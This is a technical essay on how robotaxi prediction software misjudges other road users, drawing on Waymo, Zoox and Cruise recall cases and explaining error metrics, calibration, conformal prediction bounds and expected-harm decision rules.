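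Waymo's case that December involved a much stranger object, a pickup that a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the centre turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) reports that both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither car was carrying a rider.

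Waymo blamed the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. It has not said which path the software expected the pickup to take. Cars normally move in the direction they point, and trailers normally follow the vehicle towing them. This pickup did neither, so software that assumed either pattern would have wrongly predicted that the pickup would leave the place where it stayed.

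The second collision is more useful for estimating risk. The formula for decision reliability, R = e^(−m/M), assumes that harmful errors occur independently. Two human drivers might both have misread the pickup, but probably in different ways. Two Waymos running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes when they encounter the same object. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, and they may well have been in its first 10 million driverless miles. But in a large fleet, the number of collisions from one rare object depends on how many cars pass it before the company intervenes.

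### The car in the driveway

The driveway example comes from a Zoox robotaxi's collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt. Zoox gave two accounts that differ on how the other car approached. The recall report that the company filed with NHTSA describes a car that "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway and then halts. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a public statement from Zoox in which the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. The recall covers a class of situations as well as this crash, which may explain part of the difference. The difference still matters for prediction, because a quick approach is much stronger evidence than a slow one that the car will pull out.

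According to the public statement, the other car stopped while still in the shoulder lane. If so, it never entered the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi had steered right to pass behind it, and that seems to have taken the robotaxi towards a car that was giving way. A less confident forecast would have favoured braking in lane, which was safe whether the other driver stopped or kept going.

Zoox grounded its driverless cars after the crash. Within two days it had found through simulation and analysis that the fault could cause a collision only above 40 mph, so it restarted service in lower-speed areas while it repaired the software. The affected versions had been on the road since August 2024, more than eight months earlier.

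### An error about what had already happened

Predicting the future is harder if the software is wrong about the present. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and found more errors than the company's summary suggests.

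The first error came well before the Cruise hit anyone. As the woman crossed its lane against the pedestrian signal, the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The car kept accelerating, from about 5 mph to 13 mph, and she did clear its lane in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise hit her, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software "did not consider" that the two might collide. It checked their paths only for conflicts with the Cruise's own path, and the car kept going.

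The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise did. Less than a second later, the Cruise stopped tracking her reliably. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise hit her, when she was 6.6 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 18 mph. Exponent calculated that the Cruise would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its first braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

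The car then misclassified the crash, which wasn't a prediction error in the usual sense. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), its collision detector registered a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. After a frontal collision with a person, it should have stayed where it was. Instead, it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker could look at the scene. Its map contributed to the error by not showing that the car was already in the outermost lane. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly after the crash and didn't classify or track them.

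The car might have continued dragging the woman for as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body held back a wheel, the wheel spun, and the software treated the spin as a fault in the car's ability to move, not as a sign that it was dragging someone.

Zoox had a milder version of this problem in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider ran into one of its stopped robotaxis and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move but didn't touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or barely moving could lose track of somebody lying right next to it. Once that happened, the car could no longer predict the person's movements.

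### Sorting the mechanisms

Neither of the two best-documented cases was traced to a malfunction. Uber's automated driving system reported no sensor or system fault on the night of the Tempe crash, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the Cruise pedestrian dragging. The software worked as its designers intended, but the design was inadequate for those situations. Engineers who look only for malfunctions will miss these errors, so it's more useful to sort them by how the forecast, or the response to it, went wrong.

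| Mechanism | How it leads to harm | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | The software expects behaviour typical of the wrong kind of object | Tempe; the side-impact label in the Cruise dragging |
| Unfamiliar object | The object moves in a way that the software's usual assumptions exclude | Waymo's towed pickup |
| Overconfidence | The plan depends on one outcome, and another one happens | Zoox's driveway; Cruise's bus |
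| Lost history | The software discards or loses evidence that it already had | Tempe; the Cruise dragging; Zoox's fallen rider |
| Deliberate delay | The software detects an emergency but holds back its response | Tempe |
| Two hazards in conflict | The response to one predicted collision exposes the car to another | Cruise's left turn; Zoox's braking for motorcyclists |

The categories overlap, and some cases could arguably be classified differently. The articulated bus could count as an unfamiliar object, for example, although such buses are common in San Francisco and Cruise's software had recognised it. How a prediction failed matters mainly because it determines the fix, and fixing one kind of failure can make another worse.

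Prediction can fail because the software discards an object's history too soon or relies on it too long. Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions even if its label changed, which would have helped in Tempe. Cruise's car hit a bus because its software kept relying on an old estimate of the front section while the rear was visibly slowing. A tracker has to keep a record of a person who disappears behind a van, but discard that record once new evidence contradicts it.

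Delay involves a similar trade-off. Waiting a second filters out false alarms, any of which might make the car brake suddenly and cause a motorcyclist to hit it from behind. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph in Tempe. A shorter delay, or partial braking while the software checked the hazard, might have kept some of the benefit with less risk.

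Better probabilities would help most with overconfidence. If Zoox's software had given a substantial chance to the other car stopping, the planner could have braked, which was a safe option. Better probabilities would have done little in Tempe, because the software never had a sensible list of possible paths to assign them to. For the towed pickup, too, lowering the confidence in a wrong path would not have helped unless the right path was also on the list.

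### Errors that never reach the road

Driving software makes many more mistakes than passengers notice. An error in perception can change how the car moves only if it persists through each later stage. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on deliberate interference with vehicle sensors, sets out the conditions for this to happen, most of which apply equally to accidental errors.

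Another sensor may correct the mistake first. If a camera registers a shadow as an object but the lidar detects nothing there, software that combines their data can discard the false object. An error that lasts for a single frame may also disappear in tracking, because the tracker is designed for objects that persist and move smoothly. Zhang and colleagues treat a steady error across many frames as necessary to mislead the predictor. But tracking can also make an intermittent error continuous by filling in the frames in which the sensors were right.

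Prediction can make a small error larger. Suppose a tracker's estimate of a cyclist's sideways speed is off by 0.3 metres per second. After three seconds the forecast position is off by 0.9 metres, which may be enough to wrongly place the cyclist inside or outside the car's lane. The error affects the car's plan only if the car's path goes near that spot, so the same error about a cyclist on the far side of a dual carriageway would have no effect.

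Lower speeds also help prevent collisions by giving the software more time to correct a bad forecast. The robotaxi in the driveway example had about one second before it had to brake, but at 30 mph it would have had about three. If the software took two seconds to correct an overconfident forecast, the robotaxi would crash at the higher speed but only have to brake firmly at 30 mph. This is probably why Zoox's fault was dangerous only above 40 mph, although the company has not published the details. The software may have been making the same bad forecasts on slower streets.

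Finally, a car can respond correctly without identifying what is ahead. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise was no longer reliably recognising the pedestrian, but it still detected "occupied space" ahead and braked. This check didn't depend on the right label or a forecast, though it came far too late to prevent the impact. Uber's software lacked an effective version of it. The software treated an unknown object as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path, and a person crossing the road isn't in the path until the last moment.

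### What the records leave out

Crash and recall records are therefore a poor sample of prediction errors. They contain the errors that happened close to another road user, at a speed that left no time for correction, and when nobody else got out of the way. Suppose a fleet mislabels 10,000 objects and makes 100 overconfident forecasts, and each kind of error leads to one recorded crash. Someone using only the records would conclude that the two errors are equally common. In this example, mislabeling is 100 times as common, but an overconfident forecast is 100 times as likely to cause a crash. To measure both rates, engineers also need the harmless errors, which are in the companies' logs.

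Recall reports also depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. In all three of Cruise's reports and in Waymo's, the field for the cause of the defect is filled in with "NR", for "not reported". The company usually describes the repair as a new software release and states that the problem would not recur, but does not publish the tests that would let an outsider check this claim.

The dragging case shows that such an account can contradict the evidence. Cruise's recall report says the car braked "aggressively" before it made contact, but Koopman's timeline puts the hard braking after the impact. When Cruise published the analysis by its consultant Exponent, it wrote that the car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian, even though the analysis found that earlier braking would have avoided her. More seriously, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging on the morning after the crash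 but did not mention it in their meetings with regulators. They played or tried to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably prevented officials in three of those meetings from seeing it properly. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired after the suspension, found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive the regulators.

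Regulators also affect what enters the record. Cruise filed the left-turn recall after NHTSA suggested it, saying it was deferring to the agency's position. Without that suggestion, the public might never have learned of the forecast. Zoox's chronology of its hard-braking problem describes two collisions. NHTSA obtained data on the hard stops that the software had commanded, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. One didn't qualify for reporting under the agency's standing order on crashes, so a search of crash reports alone would have missed it.

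More recent recalls mostly concern other kinds of failure. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems that might drive into standing water, and in June it acknowledged another for systems that might enter closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software that might not detect heavy smoke, and Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 over its behavior around school buses. This shift could mean that forecasts of other road users have improved, that larger fleets now meet more floods and roadworks, or that companies describe their faults differently. The recall reports don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

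The records probably also understate prediction errors in end-to-end systems, because these systems may not produce a forecast that the company can identify as wrong. If a car driven by a single network had hit the back of that San Francisco bus, its maker might have been able to report only that the car braked too late.

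## Measuring prediction error and putting a bound on it

A company's logs contain the harmless prediction errors that crash records leave out. These errors are easy to find in principle, because a few seconds after each forecast the car has recorded where the other road user went. They are harder to score, because the usual measures give the size of an error in metres, which is a poor guide to its danger, and put no bound on how wrong the next forecast could be.

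### Distance between forecast and outcome

A displacement error is the distance between a predicted position and the position actually reached. Because a forecast covers many moments, researchers condense its errors into one number, usually in one of two ways. With T moments, predicted positions ŷₜ and actual positions yₜ, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) as

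ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖.

Most predictors output several paths, at most one of which can match what the road user actually does. Averaging the error over all of them would give a predictor a worse score for listing alternatives, so benchmarks often score only the path that came closest. These scores are called minADE and minFDE. Miss rate is the share of cases in which no path ends within a set distance of the actual end point, often 2 metres.

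Take the car creeping out of the driveway, and suppose it moves forward 1 metre and stops. The software had listed two paths. (The numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

| Seconds ahead | Actual distance moved | Path A: pulls out (95%) | Error | Path B: stops (5%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 1 m | 3 m | 2 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m |
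| 3 | 1 m | 6 m | 5 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m |

Path A has an ADE of 2.3 metres and an FDE of 5 metres. Path B scores 0.3 metres on both. The best-of-two score is therefore 0.3 metres, and the case doesn't count as a miss, even though the software gave path A a 95% probability. A forecast as overconfident as Zoox's in Las Vegas could do very well on this measure if its list included a stopping path.

### Equal errors, unequal danger

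Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 mph. A van in the next lane, with nothing near it, travels 2 metres farther than the software predicted. A pedestrian who the software predicted would wait at the kerb is 2 metres into the road. Both forecasts have a final error of 2 metres, but only the second error matters, because it delays braking and could kill the pedestrian.

The direction of the error matters even for the same person. If the software had predicted that she would be 2 metres into the road and she had waited at the kerb, the error would again be 2 metres, but the car would have stopped unnecessarily.

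Averaging makes this worse, because most road users are easy to predict. If the error is 0.2 metres for 49 road users and 3 metres for one pedestrian, the average is 0.26 metres. Suppose a new version of the software halves the 49 small errors but raises the pedestrian's to 5 metres. The average falls to 0.20 metres, so the new version scores better on a benchmark even though it is more dangerous on the road.

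### Does a smaller error mean safer driving?

Da and colleagues tested directly whether lower prediction error goes with better driving. They gave one planner the forecasts of three learned predictors, one at a time, with six predicted paths for each road user. They ran the planner in simulation on 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded urban driving, and used a driving score that combined collisions, jerky motion and travel time. Lower error was associated with slightly worse driving for all three predictors, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42 for average and final error.

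Each correlation belongs to a single predictor, so it compares easy scenes with hard ones and doesn't show that a more accurate predictor does harm. In a traffic jam, for example, other cars barely move and are easy to predict, while the robotaxi makes poor progress whatever its software does. The correlation with collisions alone, which is more relevant to safety, was close to zero (0.12 at most). The replacement score that Da and colleagues propose, which gives credit for covering many possible paths in critical scenes, did better but reached only 0.18 to 0.27.

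Comparing whole driving systems avoids the problem of mixed scenes, though it leaves far fewer data points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for end-to-end models. Here the displacement error is the distance between the path the model planned and the one a human drove. Among seven models, the one with the lowest error (0.73 metres) had the second-worst driving score when it controlled a simulated car, and the model with the best score had an error of 0.92 metres. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score (p = 0.43), but recalculating it from the seven pairs in the paper gives −0.14. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

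A different score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. It correlated much better with the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But the driving score also penalises slowness, and the progress component alone predicted it better (0.83) than the collision component alone (0.45). A high correlation with a driving score therefore only partly reflects safety.

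In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran an end-to-end model called VaVAM in a photorealistic simulator and measured how far its plans lay from the human driver's path. The plans were closer to that path in episodes that ended in a collision, with a median distance of 1.2 metres, than in episodes that the model completed, where the median was 2.0 metres.

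This comparison also mixes scenes, since collisions may be more common in tight, slow traffic, where every plan covers a short distance and can't have a large error. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing results on the same scenes. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each plan while keeping its end point fixed, which changed its average displacement error by about 3 centimetres. VaVAM's driving score rose from 23 to 40 out of 100. Before smoothing, 44% of the points in its plans had required turning, accelerating or braking beyond set limits. Such faults have little effect on average displacement error, and final displacement error measures only the last point. In VaVAM's plans, overlap with other vehicles was highest midway, at 8.2% of points 2.5 seconds ahead, and fell to 3.5% at the end.

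Even so, the gain was mostly in smoothness. On the full set of 185 test scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, but its collision score rose only from 52 to 54. The experiment shows that displacement error can fail to reflect whether a car is able to follow its plan. It is weaker evidence that the error fails to reflect danger, and it concerns the car's own path, not its forecasts of what other people will do.

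For pedestrian forecasts, the largest errors may be more informative than the mean error. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, trained a small network on drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany. The network predicted 2.4 seconds of each pedestrian's movement from the previous 1.6 seconds. They then retrained it with a 20% heavier penalty on errors above 1 metre along either axis of the map. The mean error fell by 9.5%, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, while the number of forecasts with an average error over 1 metre fell by 34.8%, from 247 to 161 out of 59,095.

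A pedestrian walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, which at 40 mph is enough to turn a timely stop into a serious collision. The final error is more worrying than the average, because about 10% of the retrained network's forecasts were still more than 1 metre out at the end. The counts are also less reliable than they look. Successive forecasts started 0.2 seconds apart, and the test set can have contained no more than about 420 people, so a few people whose movements were hard to predict could account for many of the 161 large errors. Avineri and colleagues chose the 1-metre threshold themselves and warn against reading their result as a reduction in crash risk.

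In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed forecasts inside three learned driving models and observed the effect on the plan, which none of the studies above did. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a nearby vehicle's forecast position and the car's own planned movement from a model's internal activity. When a probe showed a wrong forecast, they shifted the activity towards the correct position and read the plan again. The correction repaired the plan in 20 of 34 cases: 8 of 16 for the first model, 5 of 5 for the second and 7 of 13 for the third.

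So better forecasts often produce better plans. But with 34 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 42% to 74%. The researchers also did not let the corrected models continue driving, so the repaired plans appeared only in the probe's readings, and the probes were coarse, with grid cells 12.5 metres across. The study still helps to reconcile the others, because it shows how a model can predict most vehicles well for most of a journey but be late in predicting the one it hits. Jeon and colleagues looked at when the forecasts arrived and found that, before simulated collisions, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second. A car at 40 mph that needs half a second to react must begin responding about 1.8 seconds before impact to stop in time.

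### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

If only some errors affect the plan, a measure can give those errors more weight. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues that evaluations should penalise hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) had already proposed a way to do this.

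The method starts with a cost function, which gives each possible plan a price for things such as coming too close to another road user. It learns the prices from recordings of human drivers. It then calculates how quickly the cost changes as each road user's predicted position changes. That rate of change, the gradient, becomes the weight wᵢ on road user i's error eᵢ. In its simplest form the score is

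weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Suppose errors on the van in the next lane have a weight of 0.05 and errors on the pedestrian at the kerb have a weight of 0.95. One predictor is wrong by 2 metres on the van and 0.2 metres on the pedestrian, and a second is wrong by 0.2 metres on the van and 2 metres on the pedestrian. Both have an unweighted average error of 1.1 metres, but the weighted error is 0.29 metres for the first and 1.91 metres for the second. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) extends this weighting to errors in detecting objects.

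A gradient describes the effect of a small change, however, and the worst errors are large. If the software wrongly places a cyclist three lanes away, moving that forecast by a few centimetres doesn't change the car's plan, so the error gets almost no weight even if the cyclist is directly ahead. A slower check avoids this weakness by running the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the path the cyclist actually took. The error was harmless if both runs produce the same plan, but harmful if the plan based on the forecast would have hit the cyclist, whatever the size of the error in metres.

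The result applies only to the planner used in the measurement. A cautious planner that slows near every driveway can tolerate errors that would make a less cautious one crash, so engineers need to repeat the measurement when they change the planner, even if the predictor stays the same.

### Checking the probabilities

Calibration tests the probabilities a predictor assigns, such as the 95% and the 5% in the driveway table, which displacement measures leave out. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. To test a predictor, engineers group its forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the predicted event happened in each group. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and the points for a perfectly calibrated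 predictor lie on the diagonal.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, which averages the gaps across groups and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |observed frequency − stated probability|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in group b and N the total. This weighting suits weather better than driving. Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In the other 1,000, the software gives a 1% chance that a car will stop in its path, and the car stops 10% of the time. The software is wrong by a factor of ten where a mistake could kill, but the ECE is only 0.01 × 0.09, or 0.0009. Engineers should look at that group separately.

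Testing predicted probabilities of rare events also takes a lot of data. If the software predicts a 1% chance of stopping in each of 200 encounters, two stops would be normal, but so would none or four, and a true rate of 2% would produce similar numbers. In 2,000 encounters, a true rate of 1% would nearly always produce between 12 and 29 stops, while 2% would produce about 40. Testing a predicted probability of 0.1% equally well takes about 20,000 encounters. After n independent encounters without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% after 300 encounters.

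These encounters can be routine, without a crash or even a near miss. Drivers stop in driveways every day, usually with plenty of room, and each stop tests the forecast. A fleet can therefore check the probability of the event that leads to a crash long before it has had enough crashes for a useful count.

A predictor can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in particular places. A stated probability of 5% may be right on average if the true figure is 1% on quiet streets and 9% outside a school. A predictor also needs to separate cars that are likely to stop from those that aren't. If it gives every creeping car a 30% chance of stopping and 30% of them stop, it is perfectly calibrated, but the planner can't use it to tell which ones are likely to stop.

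Engineers can often repair calibration without retraining the network. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) describes the standard approach, which uses data kept out of training to adjust the output probabilities. If events given a 1% probability happen 10% of the time in that data, the software reports 10% instead. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) applied such corrections to predictions of whether small camera-controlled vehicles and a balancing pole would stay safe. The uncorrected predictors typically gave too high a probability to the outcome they rated more likely, and correction reduced this error even for long-range predictions. For the rarest events, though, the correction is based on only a handful of cases, which limits its reliability.

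### Turning past errors into a bound

A planner can use a bound on the prediction error more easily than an average error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates such a bound from past errors, with a stated probability that the next error will fall within it.

Suppose engineers record the largest displacement error in each of 999 past encounters that were not used in training. If a new encounter comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 990/1,000, or 99%, chance of being among the 990 smallest. If it is, at most 989 past errors are smaller, so it can't exceed the 990th smallest past error. That past error is therefore a bound with 99% coverage.

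Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the general rule. With K calibration cases and an accepted failure probability ε, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than K, there is no finite bound. Coverage of 99% therefore requires at least 99 cases.

The argument works for any predictor, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. A bad predictor gets a wider bound than a good one, but the bound is just as valid. The cases do have to be interchangeable, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Ten forecasts a second for 100 seconds produce about 1,000 errors, but if they all concern the same bus, they don't amount to 1,000 cases.

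Because the engineers noted the largest error in each encounter, their bound forms a single tube around the whole predicted path. If they had instead set a separate 99% bound for each of 80 moments in an 8-second forecast, the method would guarantee only a 20% chance that the road user stayed within all 80, because the 1% failures could all fall in different encounters. If the predictor lists several paths, engineers can measure the error from the nearest one and put a tube around each.

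The planner then keeps the robotaxi out of the tube. If the bound is 2.4 metres and the robotaxi needs at least 1 metre of clearance, it must stay at least 3.4 metres from the predicted path, nearly the width of a lane. A bound that wide may leave no room to pass a cyclist, so a better predictor still helps by narrowing the tube.

When conditions match, the method works much as the theory predicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used it to correct the uncertainty regions around forecasts of highway traffic. The correction brought their coverage, which had been substantially off, close to the 95% target.

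### How much a 99% bound leaves out

Even with 99% coverage, errors will exceed the bound often in a large fleet. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, with two relevant encounters per mile, has 4 million encounters a week, and the error will exceed the bound in about 40,000 of them. Most of these errors will be harmless, for the same reasons that most prediction errors are. But the method doesn't limit their size, so they could exceed the bound by 10 centimetres or 10 metres.

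A stricter bound requires far more data. Coverage of 99.99995%, the reliability needed for one harmful error per million miles, would take 1,999,999 calibration encounters. The bound would equal the largest error among them, so a single freak case or faulty recording would set it. Conformal prediction is sensible for handling ordinary uncertainty, but it can't by itself show that a fleet is safe enough.

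The 99% is also an average over encounters. Suppose 90% of encounters are easy and the bound covers 99.9% of those. It could then cover only 90.9% of the difficult ones and still reach 99% overall, so a pedestrian at a complicated junction would get much less protection than the overall figure implies. Engineers can calibrate separately for junctions, cyclists or night driving, but they then need enough cases from each group.

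The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one, and it may by chance contain few large errors. If they set the bound at the 990th smallest of 999 errors, the true coverage reaches 99% for only about 54% of possible sets. Using the 995th smallest raises that share to about 97% but widens the tube. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that, for nuScenes vehicle forecasts, the standard method met its target on average but did not give the required confidence for a single calibration set, while stricter versions did.

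The same paper set a bound with 90% coverage using vehicles driving straight, then applied it to turning vehicles. Coverage fell to 66.9%, so the bound failed for about one turning vehicle in three. A version that allowed for the change in driving conditions restored coverage to 90.5%. Such a correction needs an estimate of how the new conditions differ, which is easier to get for a known shift from straight roads to turns than for the first snow in a new city. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also reports valid coverage under several kinds of change, though in a simulator.

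### When the bound changes the traffic

A bound on prediction error can stop holding once a robotaxi acts on it, because other drivers may respond to the change in its driving. Suppose engineers collect their 999 encounters with a car that passes close to driveways, then add a bound that makes it keep more distance. Some drivers now use the extra space to pull out, so their behaviour no longer matches the calibration data, even though the streets and the predictor haven't changed.

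Binny and Dixit simulated this with small groups of vehicles that reacted to one another. When three vehicles used a bound calibrated once to fail 10% of the time, it failed 40.4% of the time. With two vehicles and a target of 15%, it failed only 0.3% of the time, which was too cautious and sometimes left the vehicles in deadlock. Because the failure rate can shift in either direction, engineers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. Crashes were far rarer than failures of the bound. Only 2.3% of the three-vehicle runs with the 40.4% failure rate ended in a collision.

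Their remedy is to calibrate, drive with the new bound, collect fresh data and calibrate again. After four rounds, the failure rate in the three-vehicle case was 11.0%, or 7.1% if they also retrained the predictor each time. The process settles only if other road users respond mildly enough to each change. Without retraining, the bounds settled at first but began to move again when the simulation continued.

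Repeated calibration leaves a gap, because each new bound rests on data from the previous way of driving. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, close it by adding an allowance for how far people's paths could shift in response to the next change. Suppose the car currently uses a bound of 2 metres, and new data suggest that 1 metre would be enough. If every metre of change in the bound can move other people's paths by up to 0.25 metres, the smallest safe new bound r satisfies

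r = 1 + 0.25 × (2 − r),

which gives 1.2 metres. The car drives with that bound, and the engineers repeat the calculation with the data it collects.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90% coverage target, the coverage of a bound fixed at the start fell to nearly zero, while the version with the allowance stayed at its target. The drop was this large partly because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a predictor that left out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. In a second simulation, with drones that had learned to avoid one another, even the simpler methods had no collisions. The larger difficulty is obtaining the figure of 0.25 for how strongly a pedestrian reacts. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation because they wrote the equation, but on a street they have to estimate it, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

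### Bounds that adjust while the car drives

Adaptive conformal methods take a different approach and correct the bound as outcomes arrive. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the basic version, which replaces the fixed failure probability with a working value that changes over time. In the standard update,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target, γ the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. A lower αₜ means a wider bound. With a target of 1%, one miss lowers αₜ by 0.99γ and one success raises it by 0.01γ, so it takes 99 successes to undo the effect of a miss. If rain makes forecasts worse, misses accumulate and the bound widens without anyone having to tell the software that it is raining.

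This repairs the long-run average even when conditions drift, but a crash takes seconds. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves a limit on the share of misses along a single run, which holds with high probability. The limit is the target plus a calibration tolerance and a third term that shrinks as forecasts accumulate:

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT),

where T is the number of forecasts. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, this term is 1 percentage point after 10,000 forecasts, or about 17 minutes at ten a second. After the 80 forecasts of an 8-second encounter it is 125 percentage points, so the theorem would allow every one of them to miss. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the bound swing more widely after each miss. The paper's method partly compensates by starting with its most pessimistic bound, when it has least data.

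Feedback also arrives late, because the software can't score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. In that time, a robotaxi at 45 mph covers the 60 metres to the driveway. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) handles the delay by using errors from the latest time interval to set the bound for the next one. This helps when conditions change gradually, such as when a road gets wetter, but not the first time a driver does something new.

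The newest paper, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), tries to combine these repairs. It points out that one recent adaptive method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, and that the bounds of an iterative method have been proven to settle eventually, but not to hold after each update. Its own method is designed to provide coverage after each update, from a limited set of data, by limiting how much a change in the robots' behaviour can alter the errors. On public roads, that limit would again depend on how strongly other road users react to the car.

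## Choosing an action when the prediction is uncertain

Even with a well-calibrated forecast, the planner has to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against the minor but certain downside of avoiding it, and it has to do this several times a second. Engineers have several rules for making this choice, and different rules can lead to opposite actions for the same forecast.

Take the car in the driveway again, with only two options. The robotaxi can drive on or brake hard. With nobody close behind, hard braking costs 1 unit, for the discomfort and delay. A crash costs 100. If the robotaxi drives on, it crashes if the other driver pulls out, which has probability p. If it brakes, it doesn't crash. (These costs are illustrative, as are the numbers in the other worked examples below.)

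### Planning for the likeliest future

The simplest rule is to pick the most probable future, ŝ, and choose the action a that minimises

C(a, ŝ),

where C(a, s) is the cost of action a if future s happens. The planner needs only one forecast and one plan, so the calculation is fast and the driving is steady. On a motorway, where one future is usually close to certain, the rule seldom causes trouble.

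Planning for only the most likely future ignores the stakes in the driveway case. If p is 5%, the other driver will probably wait, so the robotaxi drives on, accepting an expected loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1. It would do the same if p were 49%. The software can change its plan a tenth of a second later, but by the time the other driver is more likely to pull out than wait, it may be too late to brake safely.

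### Minimising expected harm

A planner can instead count every future in proportion to its probability, and choose the action that minimises

Σₛ p(s) C(a, s).

Driving on now has an expected loss of 100p and braking has a loss of 1, so the robotaxi should brake when p exceeds 1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from braking divided by the loss from the crash that braking prevents.

This rule can also account for the danger that braking creates. Suppose a motorcyclist is close behind and has a 2% chance of hitting the robotaxi if it brakes hard, and that collision has a harm of 60. This adds 1.2 to the expected harm of braking, bringing it to 2.2, and the threshold for braking rises to 2.2%. Cruise's software had to make a similar choice between two collisions during its left turn.

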